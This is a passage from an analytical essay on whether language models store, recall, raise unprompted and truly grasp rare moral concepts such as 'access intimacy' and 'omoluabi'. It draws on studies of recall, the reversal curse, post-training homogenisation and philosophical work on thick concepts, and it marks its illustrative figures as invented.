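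Calderon and colleagues also argue that making a model bigger improves what it stores more than what it can recall. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of facts that the model hadn't encoded fell from 85 per cent in the smallest version to 23 per cent in the largest, while recall failures rose from 13 to 32 per cent. But the largest version had also encoded more facts that it could fail to recall. With thinking turned off, the smallest version recalled about 6 per cent of the facts it had encoded and the largest about 47 per cent, so size seems to help with recall too, though a large gap remains.

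### The chain for a rare fact

Minority moral concepts are rare, so averages over all facts overstate how well models know them. Calderon and colleagues used page views to identify the least and most visited fifths of their Wikipedia pages. These are the results for Gemini 3 Pro.

| | Rare facts | Popular facts |
|---|---|---|
| Encoded | 94.5% | 99.5% |
| Recalled without thinking, as a share of encoded facts | 63.3% | 84.6% |
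| Gain in recall from thinking | 20.1 points | 11.3 points |

The chance that the model has encoded a rare fact and can recall it without thinking is about 60 per cent (0.945 × 0.633). Thinking raises the recall rate to 83.4 per cent and the combined chance to about 79 per cent (0.945 × 0.834). For a popular fact, the combined chance is about 84 per cent without thinking and 95 per cent with it. Most of the loss happens at recall. Out of 100 rare facts, the model failed to encode about 5, and without thinking it failed to recall about 35 of the rest.

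Some of the rare facts that models seemed never to have stored in the studies of frequency may therefore have been lost keys.

The chain for a moral concept has an earlier link, because the facts in the benchmark all come from Wikipedia and so almost certainly reached the corpus. For a moral concept the calculation is

chance of a right answer = coverage × encoding × recall

where encoding is the share of covered concepts that the model stores, and recall is the share of stored concepts that it can produce. Nobody has measured what share of minority moral concepts a corpus covers, so the coverage figures here are invented. The encoding and recall rates are those for rare facts.

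| Coverage | Without thinking | With thinking |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 60% | 79% |
| 70% | 42% | 55% |
| 40% | 24% | 32% |

Thinking adds 19 points when the corpus covers everything but less than 8 when it covers 40 per cent, because thinking helps little when the crawler missed the page needed.

Even the figures in the top row may be too high for a small community's concept. Other sites copy and paraphrase Wikipedia pages that have few visitors, while some moral concepts appear on only a handful of pages of any kind. On the other hand, the recall rate may understate how often a user gets the right answer, because it counts a fact only if the model answers correctly in both directions and both wordings, while a user needs just one correct answer. GPT-5 passed the whole set of questions for about 65 per cent of the facts it had encoded, but passed the two reverse questions for 74 per cent.

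### Why the reverse question is harder

The best-known evidence about reverse questions comes from *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023). GPT-4 could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but couldn't say who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son was. The researchers asked it for the parents of 1,000 celebrities, and it correctly named 79 per cent of them. Given the names of those parents, it identified the celebrity only 33 per cent of the time, even though one correct answer in ten attempts counted as a success. Part of that gap may be unrelated to the direction of the question, because a celebrity's name appears far more often than a parent's and is a much better cue.

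An experiment with invented people avoids this problem. Berglund and colleagues trained GPT-3 further on short statements about them, for example that Uriah Hawthorne composed a work called *Abyssal Melodies*. Each statement appeared in 30 wordings, with the name and the description always in the same order. When the description came first in training, the model gave the right name for a description 96.7 per cent of the time. When the name came first, it never gave the right name, and assigned it no higher probability than a random one. A dictionary entry for access intimacy also puts the name first, and the woman would be asking from the description.

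The models could easily reverse a statement that was in the prompt, so the failure concerns what training leaves in the parameters. Berglund and colleagues suggest that it results from how training works. When a passage reads "Access intimacy is" followed by a definition, the training program penalises the model for predicting the definition badly, but not for failing to predict the name from the definition. In controlled experiments, *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) found that word order was the main cause, and that the models did understand what it means to reverse a relation. Training on both orders largely removed the problem.

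A large corpus usually contains a common fact in both orders. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, argue that the problem persists even with trillions of tokens because, by Zipf's law, some facts are always rare enough to appear in only one order. They propose training on every text twice, the second time with the word order reversed except within chosen parts, such as names.

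If 200 pages in a corpus explained access intimacy and one in twenty described the feeling before naming it, the model would have only ten examples in the order the woman needs. Mingus's own post is one of them, but it says little about the feeling before it introduces her term. The definition that other people quote usually comes after the name. A long essay may repeat the name after describing the feeling, but by then the model can copy the name from earlier on the page, so the essay probably does little to teach it to produce the name from a description alone.

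### From a curse to a handicap

By 2026 the gap was much smaller, at least for facts on Wikipedia. Without thinking, GPT-5 recalled 82.9 per cent of the facts it had encoded when the question followed the order of the article, and 74 per cent when it reversed that order. Thinking raised these figures by about 12 and 19 points, leaving a gap of about 2 points. Without thinking, 12 of the 13 models did worse on reverse questions.

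Surprisingly, on multiple-choice versions of the same questions, with four possible answers, none of the models did clearly worse on reverse questions, and nine did better on them. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models hold the association in both directions and that the reversal curse is a failure of recall.

Multiple choice can't quite show that. If "Love and Money" is one of the options, a model can start from that name, check what it knows about the band, and find Bobby Paterson there, so it answers the reverse question with forward knowledge. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) offer some evidence that models store facts in one direction. They studied training methods that improve performance on reversed facts, and found little sign that the improved models held a single version of each fact that works in both directions. Their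 measurements were consistent with the models storing the forward and reverse versions as separate entries. They also found that a model learns to give a name in reverse only if training makes it predict that name.

Whichever account is right, a model that can recognise a name can help the woman if the name is in its context. An assistant could list possible terms and then check each against her description. A company could also put a glossary of several hundred moral terms in the prompt, since Berglund and colleagues found no reversal problem for information given there, but someone would have to choose which communities' terms to include.

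### What thinking adds

In models that developers had trained to think, thinking recovered 40 to 65 per cent of the facts the models had encoded but didn't know without it, and less than 20 per cent of the facts they hadn't encoded. It seems odd that thinking helps with recall, since naming a band's bassist, unlike solving a maths problem, has no steps to work through. We would expect the difference between the two rates if thinking mostly helps a model reach what it has stored.

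Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) looked for the mechanism in *Thinking to Recall*. They took three models whose thinking can be turned on or off and asked them 2,000 quiz questions, most of them simple, up to 100 times each. With thinking on, the models found correct answers that they hardly ever reached with it off, even in 100 attempts.

Some of the benefit comes from extra computation, regardless of what the intermediate text is. The researchers replaced the thinking of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the sentence "Let me think", repeated until it was as long as the original. Accuracy rose from 20.6 per cent without thinking to 26.2 per cent on one set of questions, and from 45.7 to 55.4 per cent on the other. On the harder set, performance fell once the filler passed about 2,000 tokens, and it never matched real thinking.

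The rest comes from what the model writes. Without thinking, Gemini 2.5 Flash got the tenth king of Nepal wrong. With thinking, it listed the kings in order and arrived at Birendra. The researchers then took the facts from its thinking, removed any that gave away the answer, and gave the remaining facts to the model with thinking switched off. It got the king right again. They call this factual priming, by analogy with how one idea brings related ideas to mind in people.

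Priming can also mislead. A version of Gemini with web search checked the facts that the model had written while thinking. On the harder questions, the final answer was right 41.4 per cent of the time when all those facts were correct and 26.4 per cent when at least one was wrong. On the easier questions, the figures were 71.1 and 32.2 per cent. A difficult question could lead to both wrong facts and a wrong answer, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question, and a gap remained.

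For the woman, it would help if the model first recalled the disability justice movement, the words its members use, and perhaps Mingus's name, since these would make it more likely to recall "access intimacy". If it starts with kindness at work or the early signs of love, it gives advice about those instead. It could also invent a term while thinking and include it in the answer.

Current models may not be using thinking as well as they could. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt (2026) tested four models on general knowledge questions with and without an added instruction to think step by step. Such models don't need that instruction for maths or code, but it helped them remember facts, which showed that they don't do their best thinking by default on recall tasks. Further training that rewarded right answers also improved their recall.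 Developers could presumably do the same for moral vocabulary, if someone wrote the questions.

### The question the woman would really ask

Calderon and colleagues' figures are for questions that fit exactly one answer. If their tests covered access intimacy, the questions would look something like the first three rows of this table. The last row is closer to what the woman would type.

| Test | What the model receives |
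|---|---|
| Encoding | Mingus's definition of access intimacy, cut off just before "access needs" |
| Forward question | What is access intimacy? |
| Reverse question, as in the benchmark | What does Mia Mingus call the feeling that someone understands your access needs? |
| Reverse question from someone who lacks the word | My colleague always checks for steps before he suggests lunch. Is there a word for how close I feel to him? |

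The reverse question about Love and Money contains two proper names, Bobby Paterson and Friends Again, and both are clues to the answer. When a reversed question had several possible answers, the program added a detail. For example, many films could have premiered at the 18th Rome Film Festival, so the question about *There's Still Tomorrow* also includes the director's name. If such a detail made the question too easy, the program dropped the fact. One check removed 31.5 per cent of the remaining facts because the forward and reverse questions didn't make a valid pair or were trivial.

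The woman can't add the detail that would single out access intimacy, because she doesn't know what distinguishes it from similar concepts such as gratitude. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) makes the related point that swapping the two halves of a true statement doesn't always give another true statement. Access intimacy is a kind of comfort with another person, but most comfort with another person isn't access intimacy. A model that suggested "gratitude" would be less clearly wrong than one that named the wrong bassist, and the benchmark can't score that kind of answer.

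Other tests of finding a word from its description have also used easy cases. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2024) tests language models as reverse dictionaries, which find a word from its definition. It uses concrete nouns with highly informative descriptions, and acknowledges that this favours the models. Words for moral feelings are abstract and hard to describe.

Calderon and colleagues compared formal and casual wordings of the same questions in 104 statistical tests and found no significant difference, so people who write casually may be at little disadvantage. But the casual wordings kept the proper names, so the tests don't show what happens when someone describes a situation in words that no page about the concept uses.

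The optimists can fairly say that a quiz is also too strict a test. The woman can recognise a good answer, so the model only has to include "access intimacy" among ten suggestions, with a sentence about each. Gekhman and colleagues' results support this approach, since models given many attempts produced right answers that they often missed on a single attempt. If the list included Mingus's term and a fair explanation, the woman might stop reading there, but she would also have to reject the other nine suggestions, some of which the model might have made up.

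Researchers could test this properly by giving a model accounts in which disabled people describe access intimacy without naming it. They could ask the model for ten terms and have readers who know the concept judge whether it belongs on the list. They should also include accounts of ordinary kindness, because a model that suggests access intimacy to everybody with a thoughtful colleague hasn't usefully recalled the concept. The accounts and readers wouldn't be hard to find, and testing a few hundred concepts this way would be much more informative about the third premise than asking more questions about bands.

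### Searching the web instead

Many chatbots can now search the web before they answer, which seems to make all this less important. If a search finds Mingus's post, the text goes into the prompt. It then no longer matters whether the user asked by name or by description, and the assistant can credit Mingus and link to her site. Search can also find a term that a community coined after the model's training ended.

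Calderon and colleagues reply that knowledge stored in the parameters is still essential for fluency, speed and combining ideas across contexts. That is reasonable for facts that come up in the middle of a longer piece of writing, though their experiments don't test it. The argument is less persuasive for the woman, who could wait ten seconds for a better answer.

The bigger problem for the optimists is that search changes their claim. If the assistant gets the concept from Mingus's site, then the web is the repository and the model is a very good way to search it. That would still be valuable, but the value would depend much less on the model having trained on more text than anyone could read. Search also finds only pages that are still online and public. A blog deleted after a crawler copied it may survive in a model's parameters, but a web search can't find it there.

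An assistant that can search still needs recall, because it has only the woman's story about lunch to base a query on. A search for colleagues who check for steps would probably return advice on accessible restaurants. To do better, the assistant has to guess that disability activists have written about closeness, then search with words like theirs. That guess can only come from its training. An imperfect memory may be enough, since a model that half remembers an activist's essay on intimacy could find the essay even if it couldn't recall the term.

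The assistant also has to decide to search. Calderon and colleagues raise this problem about thinking, which takes more computation than a direct answer, so a model should ideally use it only when its direct answer isn't good enough. That requires the model to detect that something is missing. This is fairly easy with a question about an obscure bassist, because the model either has the name or lacks it. The woman's question is harder, because a model can answer it fluently with a warm paragraph about gratitude, with nothing to show that there was a better word to look for.

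## Which moral concepts appear when nobody asks for them

Someone who asks whether there is a word for something suspects that one exists, but most people who take a moral problem to a chatbot want advice, and it doesn't occur to them that a small community may have a concept that fits. For them, the third premise of the optimistic argument holds only if the model raises the concept on its own.

Suppose the woman's oldest friend books a birthday dinner at a restaurant with three steps and no ramp, and promises that the other guests will carry her in. The woman would rather stay at home. Her friend calls her ungrateful, and the woman asks a chatbot whether she is in the wrong. Advice about respect, boundaries and honest communication could be good. The concept of access intimacy would add a way to explain why she would rather miss the dinner than be carried in.

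### Four ways to put the dilemma to a chatbot

Her chance of hearing about access intimacy depends on what she adds to the story.

| What she types | What she must already know | Does the optimistic argument survive? |
|---|---|---|
| The dilemma alone | Only her own situation | Yes, if the model raises the concept unasked |
| The dilemma, and a request for lesser-known ideas that might fit | That such ideas may exist | Partly, because she needs no names but has to choose from what comes back |
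| The dilemma, and "How would disability justice activists see this?" | That the movement exists and bears on her problem | Only for people who know the tradition but not the concept |
| The dilemma, and "Is this about access intimacy?" | The concept's name | No, because she found the concept somewhere else |

Each addition makes the model's task easier but requires more from the woman. By the last row she is asking a forward question, the kind that models answer best. The model may still explain the idea well and apply it to the dinner, but it isn't introducing a concept that is new to her.

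### Why common terms come first

Chatbot software picks each token of an answer at random, according to the model's probabilities. Suppose a woman writes to a chatbot about a quarrel over a birthday. People who write about such quarrels mostly discuss respect, selfishness and hurt feelings. The term "access intimacy", for the feeling that someone understands your access needs, appears mostly in writing on disability politics, which her message doesn't resemble. "Respect" therefore gets a much higher probability, even in a model that could define access intimacy if she asked. Once an answer has started on respect, the following sentences tend to stay there.

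Some services also discard the least likely tokens. With a setting called top-p at 0.9, the software keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to 90 per cent, and chooses only from those. The first token of a word like "omoluabi" may then have no chance of being chosen.

If each answer to the woman's dilemma has a 1 per cent chance of mentioning access intimacy, the chance that at least one of ten answers mentions it is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6 per cent. She would need 69 answers for an even chance of seeing it at least once. The rates in this table are invented too.

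| Chance per answer | At least once in 10 answers | At least once in 100 answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% |
| 5% | 40.1% | 99.4% |

The calculation assumes that every answer has the same chance of including the concept. But the 1 per cent may be an average over many users. If the concept nearly always appears for the few who write "access needs" and never for anyone else, asking again won't help the woman. The optimists can reply that chatbots have very many users. If a million people described dilemmas that the concept fits, a 1 per cent rate would still introduce 10,000 of them to it. That is a real benefit, but the woman can't count on being one of them.

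### What models say about everyday dilemmas

*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to measuring default moral vocabulary. The researchers collected 1,618 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask strangers whether they behaved badly, and 51,776 judgements by commenters, about 32 per dilemma. To make it harder for models to rely on remembered threads, they had a model rewrite each post and kept only those that it no longer recognised as coming from the forum. They then asked ten models for a judgement and a reason, as many times per dilemma as there were human judgements. A classifier identified the values in all the reasons, and the researchers grouped these into 60 categories.

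The ten values that the models mentioned most made up 81.6 per cent of all their mentions, compared with 35.2 per cent for the humans' top ten. Nine values were on both lists, so the models mostly used the same popular values as humans, but these made up a much larger share of the models' mentions. Autonomy alone accounted for 22.3 per cent of the models' mentions and 5.5 per cent of the humans'.

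The comparison is a little unfair to the models, because it compares many people with a few systems that each answered many times. One commenter who replied 32 times would presumably repeat their favourite values too. But the optimists claim that a model offers what the crowd knows, so the crowd is the right standard. The study can't show whether minority moral concepts appeared, because sorting values into 60 broad groups would put access intimacy under "care" or "inclusivity". Inclusivity came first among the values that Russo and colleagues say models underuse. They put that gap at 41 per cent, which is hard to reconcile with their other figures, since the share of mentions that went to values outside the top ten was about three and a half times as large for humans as for models.

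These models date from 2024 and early 2025. *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026) covers newer ones, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5. It sorts the alternatives that people and models proposed in advice dilemmas into 16 values. The two most frequent values made up 40 per cent of the humans' answers and between 32 and 45 per cent of each model's, so the models' range of values was not clearly narrower. The models named respect much more often, in 5.3 to 11.3 per cent of answers, compared with 1.3 per cent for humans. These percentages seem to be out of about 150 answers, which would make the human figure two answers. A list of 16 values is also too short to include rare ones.

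### How post-training sharpens the odds

One reason for such concentration is that the people who rate answers during post-training like familiar ones. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt that raters had scored as equally correct. Raters tended to find the more typical answer more helpful, where "typical" means that a model without post-training gave it a higher probability. Among answers that are equally good in other respects, the theory then predicts

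probability after training ∝ (probability before training)^γ, with γ = 1 + α/β

Here α is how strongly the raters prefer typical responses, and β is the strength of a penalty that keeps the model close to its pretrained version. Zhang and colleagues estimated α at about 0.6. If β were also 0.6, γ would be 2, and training would in effect square each probability and rescale the results to total 100 per cent. This table shows the effect on invented starting probabilities for the woman's dilemma.

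| Main idea of the answer | Before post-training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Respect | 50% | 66% |
| Compassion | 30% | 24% |
| Autonomy | 19% | 10% |
| Access intimacy | 1% | 0.03% |

Raters who knew the concept of access intimacy might reward an answer that used it well, and the formula's additional term for quality would then raise that answer's probability. Most raters have never heard of the concept, so they are unlikely to reward an answer for using it.

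Measurements on poems fit the theory. Researchers scored how much a model's poems differed, using several saved versions of one 70-billion-parameter model. The score was 45.4 per cent for the pretrained version, 20.8 per cent after training on example answers and 10.8 per cent after training on preferences. *PRISM*, a paper from October 2026, still describes post-trained models as concentrating on a small set of familiar answers, and treats post-training data as one influence among several.

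Post-training is only part of the explanation, since respect was already fifty times as likely as access intimacy in the first column of the table. A company may also instruct its chatbot to be brief and use plain words. And leaving out an unfamiliar term can be good judgement. A kind friend with a disability studies degree might talk about respect first, and mention Mingus only if the woman seemed interested.

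But the friend can notice that interest, whereas a chatbot's fluent first answer may end the search. In the philosophical paper *Pressing Matters*, Ramsoomair (2025) argues that language models reduce what José Medina calls epistemic friction, the productive tension between conflicting viewpoints that shows people the gaps in their own. She expects models not to mention such gaps unless someone explicitly prompts them to. Her argument is mainly about concepts that society as a whole lacks, and she doesn't test it on any model. It still fits the woman's case, because an answer about boundaries that makes her feel better gives her no reason to look further.

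### Asking again, or asking another model

The woman could put her dilemma to several chatbots, as she might ask several friends, but how much this would help depends on how different their answers are. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests adapted from real conversations and collected 50 answers to each request from each model. They used embeddings to measure how similar the answers were. In 79 per cent of cases, a single model's answers to a request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models had average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82. In the best-known example, the models wrote metaphors about time, and most compared it to a river.

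Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) dispute much of this in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* Jiang and colleagues' baseline was the similarity of answers to unrelated requests, which is only 0.1 to 0.2. Any two sensible answers to the same request would score higher. When Schaeffer's group compared answers that gave different ideas in response to the same request, the typical similarity was about 0.7, and 20 to 32 per cent of pairs scored above 0.8. The original pairs still passed 0.8 two to three times as often, so some sameness remains. Nobody has collected a reliable set of human answers for comparison, and time as a river is one of the oldest metaphors.

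Their data are more useful for thinking about rare concepts than either paper's headline finding. They asked 15 newer models for a metaphor for time and collected 750 answers. The river appeared in 80.5 per cent of them, and 36 other comparisons also appeared, sometimes alongside the river. Of the 37 comparisons, 23 appeared in fewer than seven answers each. Most of the variety came from five models that sometimes listed several metaphors when asked for one, and 26 of the comparisons appeared only in such lists.

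Neither paper tested moral advice, but if it works the same way, a second chatbot will usually repeat the first one's main idea, while a list of ideas from either might include something new. A direct test would give several models a few hundred dilemmas in each of the four forms above and count how often a fitting minority concept appears.

### Asking for less common ideas

Zhang and colleagues propose verbalized sampling, a method in which the user asks for a list of answers with their probabilities, such as five jokes about coffee instead of one. A stronger version asks for answers that each have a probability below 0.10. Their explanation is that the most typical reply to a request for one joke is the most typical joke, while the most typical reply to a request for a range of jokes is a varied set like those in the pretraining corpus.

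On creative writing, verbalized sampling produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much variety as a plain request. When people rated pairs of jokes from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very different), jokes from the plain request scored 1.83, jokes from a request for five scored 2.93, and jokes from verbalized sampling scored 3.01. Most of the gain on jokes came from asking for a list. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) reports that verbalized sampling did about as well as asking for all the answers, or worse. On a set of simple questions with many right answers, GPT-4o covered 92.8 per cent of the possibilities within 100 answers when asked for all of them, and 87.2 per cent with verbalized sampling.

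Restoring the variety of the corpus doesn't help much with a concept that is rare in the corpus. Suppose access intimacy has a 1 per cent chance of appearing in an ordinary answer, and the ideas that each have less than a 10 per cent chance add up to 50 per cent. If the woman asks for five of these less common ideas, and the model samples them in proportion to their chances, each has a 2 per cent chance of being access intimacy. The chance that it appears among the five is about 9.6 per cent, the same as with ten ordinary answers. She would have less to read, but she would probably still miss it.

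Asking a model for originality has limits. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings of a prompt, such as telling the model to be a poet who avoids clichés. Under the strongest rewordings, the most common idea fell from 48 per cent to about 35 per cent of the answers that a labelling model could classify. The number of different ideas did not rise significantly. The woman's request for lesser-known ideas might similarly move the answer from respect to emotional labour, which millions of people already know.

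Even so, the optimists' case is strongest here, because the user doesn't have to make the request. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that a company can add such an instruction behind the scenes. A chatbot could answer the woman's question plainly and then offer two or three ideas from communities that have thought about similar problems, without her needing to know anything in advance. The company would have to accept some irrelevant or invented suggestions, and no published test shows how often a good one would be among them.

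### Naming a tradition or changing the language

A user who knows a tradition can point the model towards it. Russo and colleagues tested a version of this by adding a few specific values to the prompt for each dilemma, drawn at random from those that human commenters used on similar topics. The top ten values' share of mentions fell from 81.6 to 51.3 per cent, and the models' judgements came much closer to the humans'. Some of this improvement probably arose because the values came from the same collection of comments that the researchers used for scoring. Prompts based on six broad moral foundations, such as care, fairness and loyalty, brought no improvement.

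This suggests that whoever writes the prompt has to make it specific. The prompt "Consider loyalty and care" is unlikely to lead a model to omoluabi. "How would a Yoruba elder judge this man's character?" is much more likely to, but few people outside Yoruba communities would think to ask it.

Users who don't know a moral tradition may not be able to draw on it just by writing in its language. Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *One Model, Many Morals*, asked 13 open models moral questions in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. The models' judgements changed with the language but did not move closer to local opinion. On a benchmark where speakers of each language had supplied the answers, the models scored 0.75 in English, 0.62 in Chinese and 0.32 in Hindi, where 1 is a perfect match.

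The reasons varied less across languages than the judgements did. In one model's explanations, utilitarian reasoning, which judges an act by its consequences, was the most common kind in every language except Hindi, where reasoning from duty was most common. Chinese prompts did not produce a clear emphasis on harmony or the group. When the researchers traced answers back to pretraining text, the related passages differed considerably between languages, so the models had apparently learned from local sources but still reasoned in similar terms.

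Farid and colleagues would have missed reasoning based on a local ideal of character, because a second model sorted the explanations into ten standard ethical theories and would have put such reasoning under the nearest one. The models also had to say whether an act was permissible, which suits rules and consequences better than ideals of character. None of the six languages is African. Still, the results are a reason to doubt that a model will use omoluabi when a Yoruba speaker describes a dilemma in Yoruba without mentioning the concept.

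### Richer vocabulary is not rarer vocabulary

In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models six classic dilemmas, such as whether a man may steal a drug to save his dying wife. They report that models with ordinary assistant training used a substantially richer moral vocabulary than base models or models tuned for writing code, with a broader range of terms about rights, dignity and fairness. This seems to contradict the idea that post-training narrows moral language.

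The evidence for this is weaker than it sounds. None of the 13 models listed is a base model, so the contrast depends largely on Qwen3-30B Coder, a model tuned for programming. The paper also doesn't report how many different moral words each model used. Coding models wrote shorter answers, 198 words on average against 241, and a longer answer has room for more moral words.

But the finding is plausible, and it doesn't conflict with the others. A pretrained model continuing a forum thread might say only that stealing is wrong but letting someone die is worse. An assistant might discuss the right to life, property rights, dignity, fairness and compassion. The assistant's answer is richer, but all five are among the best-known moral ideas in English, so an answer can use many moral terms without including a rare one.

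Post-training can therefore make answers fuller but more alike. Kasat and colleagues found that each model's reasoning was nearly the same across all six dilemmas. Asking the models to answer as a moral philosopher made no significant difference. They measured reasoning on a six-stage scale of moral development, from fear of punishment to universal principles, so an answer that used ubuntu and one that used human rights could score the same.

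### Drawing out values for an AI system

The hope that AI could widen the vocabulary used to specify its own values depends less on a single answer, because designers can collect thousands and search them for unfamiliar ideas. Even a concept with a 0.1 per cent chance of appearing in any one answer would turn up eventually, though designers would still have to recognise it among invented terms and noise. They may prefer a more systematic method, in which a pretrained model labels cases itself, with no human examples.

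One such method is Internal Coherence Maximization, which Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, applied to moral questions. It takes a pile of unlabelled claims, such as "It's polite to quit a job with no notice", and looks for the set of true and false labels that fits together best:

1. The program gives random labels to a few claims.
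2. It picks another claim, and the pretrained model proposes a label in the light of the existing ones.
3. It removes contradictions, such as labels that make A better than B and B better than A.
4. It scores the whole set by how well the model can predict each label from all the others. It keeps a change that raises the score, and occasionally one that lowers it, so that the search doesn't get stuck.
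5. The developers then train the model further on the finished labels.

The results are strong for everyday morality. Across four open models, at least 81 per cent of the labels agreed with human judgements on a sample of 2,024 everyday claims, which was better than the chatbot versions of the same models. One small model's score rose from 67 to 96 per cent on a test of commonsense ethics, but only from 49 to 60 per cent on questions about which of two outcomes is more pleasant.

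The researchers also checked whether the models affirmed 38 human rights for 213 kinds of people. The pretrained models failed in 12 per cent of cases, the chatbots in 10 per cent and the new method in 4 per cent. The improvement was smallest for religion, sexual orientation and gender identity.

These tests mostly cover judgements that many people share. The commonsense ethics test, for example, kept only items on which most of its human raters agreed. Alizadeh and colleagues say that the method appears to work only for concepts that are salient to the pretrained model, meaning prominent enough in what it has learned for it to pick them out. Minority moral concepts are the least likely to meet this condition.

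Suppose designers gave the program 200 stories about disabled people and their friends, and asked which ones show access intimacy. The program would look for the labels that are easiest to predict from one another. Kindness is a familiar concept, and a pretrained model could apply it consistently much more easily than Mingus's. The program could therefore sort the stories by whether the friend is kind and give the result a high score.

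The method would not reveal the mistake, because the score measures agreement among the labels, not agreement with disabled people. Designers could detect it by asking people who use the concept to label some of the stories, but they would first have to know that the concept exists and whom to ask.

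## Having the concept or only the word

Suppose a chatbot gives the woman with the considerate colleague the term "access intimacy". Grasp, the fourth premise of the optimistic argument, is that the model can use the concept roughly as disabled people do. A correct definition is weak evidence of that, because Mia Mingus's definition is short and many websites quote it. A model could repeat it and still be unable to say whether a particular friendship is an example.

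Understanding a moral concept involves at least three abilities. Someone may be able to repeat its definition, or to apply it to cases nobody has discussed before much as the community would. They may also see its evaluative point, meaning why the people who use the concept care about the things it covers and what they think should follow.

Models can define a concept without being able to apply it. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) reports tests of seven models on 32 concepts, none of them minority moral concepts. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 per cent of the time. The researchers then asked them to classify, generate and edit examples, and counted errors only where the model had given a correct definition. Error rates were high for every model, though newer models probably do better. A teacher can reasonably assume that a student who defines a concept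 well can also use it, but the same assumption about a model may be wrong.

### Words that describe and judge at once

In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), the philosopher Bernard Williams used the term "thick concepts" for concepts such as cruelty, courage and treachery, which both describe and evaluate. Someone who calls an act wrong condemns it but gives almost no information about it, while someone who calls it cruel also says something about suffering and the attitude of the person who caused it. "Misogynoir" likewise describes a kind of treatment and condemns it, "omoluabi" describes a character and praises it, and "access intimacy" describes a feeling and presents it as worth having.

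John McDowell argued around 1980 that nobody can learn to use such concepts entirely from the outside. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The cases that a community groups under a thick concept may have nothing in common that an outsider could describe without drawing on the community's values. A blow, a joke and a silence can all be cruel.
2. What unites the cases is that they matter in the same way to people with a certain outlook.
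3. An outsider who knew only the past cases, and not the outlook, could not tell which new cases belong with them.
4. Applying the concept to new cases therefore requires entering into the outlook, at least in imagination.

Williams agreed that imagination is needed. He thought an observer such as an anthropologist could learn to predict how a community uses a term without sharing the community's values, but only by imagining why the term matters to those who hold them.

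Access intimacy fits the argument well. A care worker who uses a form to check every venue may behave much like the woman's colleague without producing the feeling, and a stranger may produce it at once by doing something quite different. If McDowell is right and a language model can't imagine anything, the model shouldn't be able to sort these cases.

The third step is open to a serious objection. In *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000), Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith pointed out that people learn moral terms from a limited number of examples and then apply them to new cases. There must be some pattern for them to pick up, even if nobody can state it. Machine learning is good at finding such patterns. For example, programs learned to recognise cats in photographs although nobody could write down a rule that separates cats from everything else.

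I find this objection convincing, though limited. It removes the reason for thinking that a model can't grasp a concept, but it makes real examples essential, because a definition doesn't contain the pattern. A model has millions of uses of "cruel" to learn from, but for "access intimacy" it may have only a few hundred pages, many of which quote the same sentence.

### Reading about a community and growing up in one

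The sociologist Harry Collins objects that learning from the internet is not socialisation. Children acquire the foundations of moral understanding by growing up among people who react to what they do, which sociologists call primary socialisation. Collins says that language models have had nothing like this. Companies try to supply it afterwards through human feedback meant to align a model with accepted ethics. He allows that models which understood speech and recognised objects well enough might one day acquire an equivalent of primary socialisation. Until then, he wants people to watch who is socialising the models and to prevent the models from socialising us.

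A model might be missing what Collins calls collective tacit knowledge. In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), he gives several reasons why people don't put some of what they know into words. Sometimes they could explain it but never have, because they are keeping a secret or assume that everyone knows. Sometimes the knowledge is in the body, as with keeping a bicycle upright. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society, and individuals keep it up to date by taking part in that society. Riding a bicycle through traffic requires it, because cyclists have to know what a driver's glance means, which varies between cities and changes over time.

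Knowing when to call somebody an omoluabi seems to involve collective tacit knowledge. An elder who tells a young man that no omoluabi would answer back may be giving fair moral advice or silencing a justified complaint, and listeners will have a sense of which. That sense depends on the family, the town and the decade. A model could learn some of it from novels and newspaper columns, but parts of what it learned would be out of date, and it would not be able to identify which parts.

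Collins's own career offers the optimists some support. He spent decades among physicists who study gravitational waves, without doing physics himself. In a 2006 test, he answered technical questions in writing, and judges from the field could not reliably tell his answers from a specialist's. He calls this interactional expertise, the ability to talk as a practitioner does without being one. So an outsider can learn a lot through language alone. But Collins learned by talking with physicists who noticed and corrected his mistakes. Pretraining has no equivalent. Disabled people and Yoruba speakers do correct chatbots, but their corrections don't ordinarily change the model's parameters.

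### Recovering a rule from another model's labels

Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, come closest to measuring which ideas language models can pass on and which depend on knowledge of a community. They studied criteria for judging writing, such as whether a joke ends with a surprise. One test works like this:

1. A model receives a criterion and labels a set of texts yes or no.
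2. A second model sees 30 of the labelled texts, but not the criterion, and writes the rule that it thinks produced the labels.
3. The first model applies this rule to other texts.
4. The researchers compare the results with the labels that the original criterion gives for the same texts.

They decided against comparing the wording of the two rules because a model can write something that sounds like the original rule without being able to apply it, in which case it has only the word and not the concept.

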